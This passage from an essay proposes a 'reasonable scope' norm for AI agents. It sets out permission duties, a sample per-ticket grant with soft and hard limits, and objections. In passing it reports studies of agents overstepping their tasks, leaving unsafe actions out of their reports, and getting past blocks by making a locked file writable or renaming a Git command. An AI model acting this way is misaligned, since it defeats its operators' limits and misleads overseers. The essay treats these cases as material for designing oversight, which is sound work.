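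Robots.txt is a poor fit for agents that browse for a particular user. Google says that its user-triggered fetchers, which retrieve a page because a person asked for it, generally ignore robots.txt. That is reasonable for one page, since the person could have opened it in a browser. It is harder to justify when one request leads an agent to open 5,000 pages, which hardly anyone would do by hand.

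## What a "reasonable scope" norm for agents could require

Words such as "necessary" and "proportionate" don't specify an amount, so someone has to work one out. A norm of reasonable scope would help an agent do this when its permission covers far more than its task needs, as the support agent's does. How much is reasonable depends on what the task includes, which people can interpret in at least three ways.

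### Three meanings of scope

In *OverAct*, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of scope. Benchmark-authorized scope covers only what the user's literal words entail. User-preferred scope is what that particular user would actually want. Deployment-safe scope is what the operator's policies or the law permit. They can all differ for "Give me an update on my finances", the request that led an agent to call five banking tools:

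| Data the agent fetched | Do the words entail it? | Would the user want it? | Would the bank permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking balance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Savings balance | No | Probably | Yes |
| Recent transactions | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Card numbers | No | No | Perhaps, since other requests need them |
| Address and part of the social security number | No | No | No |

The answers about literal words come from the benchmark, and the others are guesses about a typical customer and bank.

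Literal scope is the easiest to agree on. Two trained annotators initially disagreed about only 22 of 240 requests, mostly over whether a moderately specific request also covered related details. But literal scope is often too narrow to be useful, and it can also be too wide. Zhang and colleagues treat harmful excess as a subset of what goes beyond the user's words, but the words themselves can cover too much. If an employee types "send me every customer's card number", the request entails reading every card number, which no sensible policy would permit.

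A workable norm would probably need to draw on the operator's policy, the user's likely wishes and the literal wording of the request. The policy would set the outer limits, and the agent would decide what to do within them using its best guess about what the user wants. When a wrong guess would be harmful and nobody is available to ask, the agent would follow the literal wording.

Guessing what users want is harder when they don't know what the agent can reach. A customer who doesn't know that the agent can open her bank transactions has had no reason to consider whether it should. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, defines a boundary violation by what the user understood they had delegated. It counts 261 of these among 695 cases.

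### What users can specify in advance

Users could write their own limits, but evidence suggests they often put off the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond its assigned tasks.

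One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest on to them. People in the third group began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but the third group blocked only 40% of the excess actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided case by case. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the excess actions, while the case-by-case group approved 40%. These approval rates aren't fully comparable, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests in it.

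None of the day's tasks required reading private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any of them. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule, but when they set their rules they couldn't have known that no task would need the information. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount or purpose. "Ask before spending more than $50" may be easier to commit to than a rule about all spending, but the experiment didn't test any of these narrower rules.

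*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) relies more on defaults. An agent may collect and use only the data necessary for the user's task unless the user explicitly allows more. Users can also sort decisions into tiers, for example by how sensitive the data is, how large the consequences are or whether the decision can be undone, and choose the tiers in which the agent may act alone. A separate control stops an agent that stays active after its task ends from expanding into new applications or acquiring new access.

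In the travel-booking prototype, the agent asks before taking any type of action the user has set no preference for, and declines the action if the user is unavailable. Under the platform's defaults, four of the six actions went ahead without approval. The proposal has no specific control for the number of records or messages, though a tier for large consequences could include one.

Kochar and colleagues also reviewed 30 AI products and found 788 privacy settings and related actions, of which only 40% had a documented default. They warn that offering too many choices could repeat the web's experience with cookie banners. Users can probably be expected to state a purpose, a spending limit and perhaps a list of recipients. The company or the agent would have to propose the other limits, as the model in OpenAI's London trip example proposes a budget.

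### Six candidate duties

The following six duties are an original synthesis, not an existing standard. Several have precedents:

1. **Take no more than the task plausibly needs.** This applies the GDPR's minimisation principle to a single task, as Kochar and colleagues do.
2. **Estimate the quantity before starting.** The *SelfAudit* prompt makes an agent list its planned tools, and OpenAI's 2025 rules suggest agreeing on a maximum cost. The addition here is to estimate records and people too.
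3. **Ask before exceeding the estimate.** Zhou and Zhang's staged authorization requires separate approval for any expansion of the agent's grant.
4. **Prefer the narrower query.** *PrivacyPeek* tests whether agents request two fields when a whole record is also available.
5. **Keep to a pace that others can absorb.** Crawl-delay is a request of this kind on behalf of websites. The duty should also protect the people who have to notice a mistake and stop it.
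6. **Report what was touched.** Spain's data protection authority wants providers to offer an activity history.

The first duty is hard to check because reviewers may disagree about what a task needed. The second makes checking easier by producing a number to compare with the log. An agent could defeat this check by estimating "up to 40,000 customers" for every ticket, so it must give a reason for each estimate, and a person or program must question it.

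Asking before going further takes up people's time, but there may be room for agents to ask more often than they do now. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegation failures, found 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 in which an agent asked unnecessarily. People may be less likely to report a needless question than a deleted file, so the true ratio could be more even.

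The duties to keep queries narrow and to limit their pace can conflict. Fetching 300 customers' refund amounts one at a time takes 300 calls, while fetching them in pages of 100 takes three and puts less load on the server. "Narrower" should therefore mean fewer people and fields, not smaller pages.

The agent's own account isn't enough for the last duty, because agents in *Agent Meltdowns* left about half of their unsafe behavior out of their final reports. The server should supply the counts, and the agent can explain why it needed the records.

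### A sample grant

The table shows what a grant for one support ticket might contain. An ordinary refund ticket needs one customer, four records and a $40 payment. The soft limits are three times those amounts, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| | Soft limit: pause and ask | Hard limit: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct customers | 3 | 20 |
| Records read, including repeats | 12 | 100 |
| Refunds | $120 in total | $500 in total, one refund per order |
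| Pace | None | 10 records at once, then 20 a minute |

The server that holds the data keeps the counts for each ticket, and any sub-agents share them. It counts every customer who appears in a search result, even if the agent never opens that customer's record. Only the ticketing system can create a ticket. At a soft limit, a person can approve a stated additional amount, up to the hard limit. Going beyond the hard limit requires a new grant.

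For a single ticket, the agent estimates one customer, four records and $40, then finishes without interruption. If its search turns up two customers named Sophia Silva, it can open both. If it gets stuck rereading one record, it has to pause before the 13th read. If it tried to copy the customer base, it would have to pause before the fourth customer, and even with approval it could not go past the 20th.

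The grant wouldn't stop the agent from opening the wrong customers' records, so the retailer should still use a narrower permission when the ticketing system identifies who is writing.

Suppose the finance department wants to audit the past year's refunds for all 40,000 customers. The agent's estimate immediately shows that the job exceeds the ticket grant's limit. Raising that limit to 40,000 would be a mistake, because it would remove the protection from every other ticket.

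A separate audit grant could cover all the customers but expose only order numbers, payments, refunds and dates. It would allow no new refunds and no messages outside the finance department. At one record per customer and 100 records a minute, the audit would take six hours and 40 minutes. A pause after the first 500 customers, five minutes in, would let someone check that the agent was doing the right job.

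A narrower query might make most of that access unnecessary. To check whether any refund exceeded the original payment, the database can compare the amounts and return only the refunds that were too large. The agent might then need to read only 60 customers' records. The narrower query won't work if the auditors need the agent to assess the notes that employees wrote about each refund.

A manager messages the agent "Look into refunds" without a ticket, so the ticket grant doesn't apply. Read literally, the request might require little more than recent totals, but the manager probably wants to know why refunds have risen. Company policy might also put records of fraud investigations off limits.

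The agent could start with weekly totals by product, which don't require opening any customer's record. If most of the increase comes from one kettle, that may answer the question. Otherwise, the agent could propose reading 20 of the 300 cases, and the manager's approval would turn a vague request into permission to read a specific number of cases. If the manager has gone home, the agent should leave the totals and the proposal for the manager and stop there.

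This exploratory grant should set the refund limit to zero, because an agent might treat a request to investigate as a request to fix something. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions roughly twice as often as the next model.

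### Judgment and enforcement

A norm that the model applies using judgment can cover things the sample grant doesn't count. The agent can leave a customer's old complaints unread because they have nothing to do with the refund, or stop after two records because it has the answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

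Permissions alone don't provide this restraint. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that did more than expected within the workspace they were permitted to use.

Agents judge scope better when the boundary is written down, but how much better depends on the model. Lim and Neo also gave coding agents a task that required changing a locked file. Without further instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra got around the lock more often than the other two models tested. When the researchers added an explicit prohibition, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 continued. A company that relied on the written rule could therefore get different protection if it switched models.

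A limit enforced outside the model doesn't depend on the agent understanding or accepting it. It can stop an agent that is stuck in a loop, following an attacker's instructions, or misreading its task. But the limit must be kept where the agent can't change it. In the locked-file test, the agent could make the file writable again. Lim and Neo also cite an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5, in which the model got past a block on the programming tool Git by giving the command another name. A counter on the retailer's database is harder to evade, because it counts the records that leave the database however the agent words its request. But it would miss records taken from a backup copy stored elsewhere.

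Suppose the agent's judgment fails on 1% of the retailer's 1,000 daily tickets. With no enforced limit, any of those ten failures could expose all 40,000 customers. With a hard limit of 20 customers per ticket, the ten failures together could expose at most 200. But if the agent had no judgment and used its full allowance on every ticket, it could read 20,000 customers' records a day, half the customer base, without breaking the limit. The retailer would also need a daily limit across all tickets, and it would still want the agent to read only one customer's records when a ticket required no more.

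Telling the agent its limit could make it take either more or less. The *OverAct* agents tended to use spare permissions, so an agent might treat a limit of 20 records as permission to read 20. But Heng's teams used fewer commands when they could see their total. Neither experiment tested a limit on records, so the retailer would have to try both telling the agent its limit and not telling it.

### Objections to the norm

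Companies often want agents because they can do bulk work, such as checking 40,000 accounts overnight. The norm allows this if the purpose requires it and the grant matches the purpose, as in the audit. But the audit grant then becomes the most attractive one to steal, and a cap on the number of customers does not protect it. An agent trying to get more data, or an attacker directing it, also has a reason to call its task an audit. The restrictions on fields and outgoing messages reduce the possible damage, but somebody still has to decide which requests are really audits.

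An agent may also stay within a numerical limit while defeating its purpose. It could read 20 celebrities' records, or compare totals to learn about people it never looked up. It could also stop at its limit and report an unfinished job as complete. Counting several quantities makes it harder to misuse access in the first way, and requiring the agent to report unfinished work helps with false reports of completion. No list of counts covers everything that matters, which is one reason to keep the duty to take only what the task needs, even though that duty is hard to check.

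Tight limits can lead people to approve everything. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 incident reports involved automatic approval. Some users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

The sample grant is meant to avoid this by requiring no approval for ordinary tickets. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which an agent can act without approval inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do. Anthropic reports that this cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. People can also approve a whole plan instead of each step, and a plan that includes "up to 60 customers" gives them something definite to judge.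 But a sandbox protects only what someone has configured it to protect, and a person who is tired of prompts may not read the plan either.

Finally, the right limit may be unknown. This hardly matters for the support agent, because a ticket usually involves one customer and a disaster involves thousands, so a hard limit of 10, 20 or 50 would prevent the disaster. Other tasks have no such gap between normal and harmful amounts. An agent researching suppliers might need ten documents one day and 900 the next, and even three numbers from the secret phone book could be too many.

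For work that varies this much, the retailer could use the agent's estimate for each task instead of a standing limit. But an agent that has misunderstood its task will give an estimate that fits the misunderstanding. If the coding agent that misread its test copy had first said it was about to delete 48,000 files, its user might have stopped it, but only if the user knew roughly how many files the copy contained.
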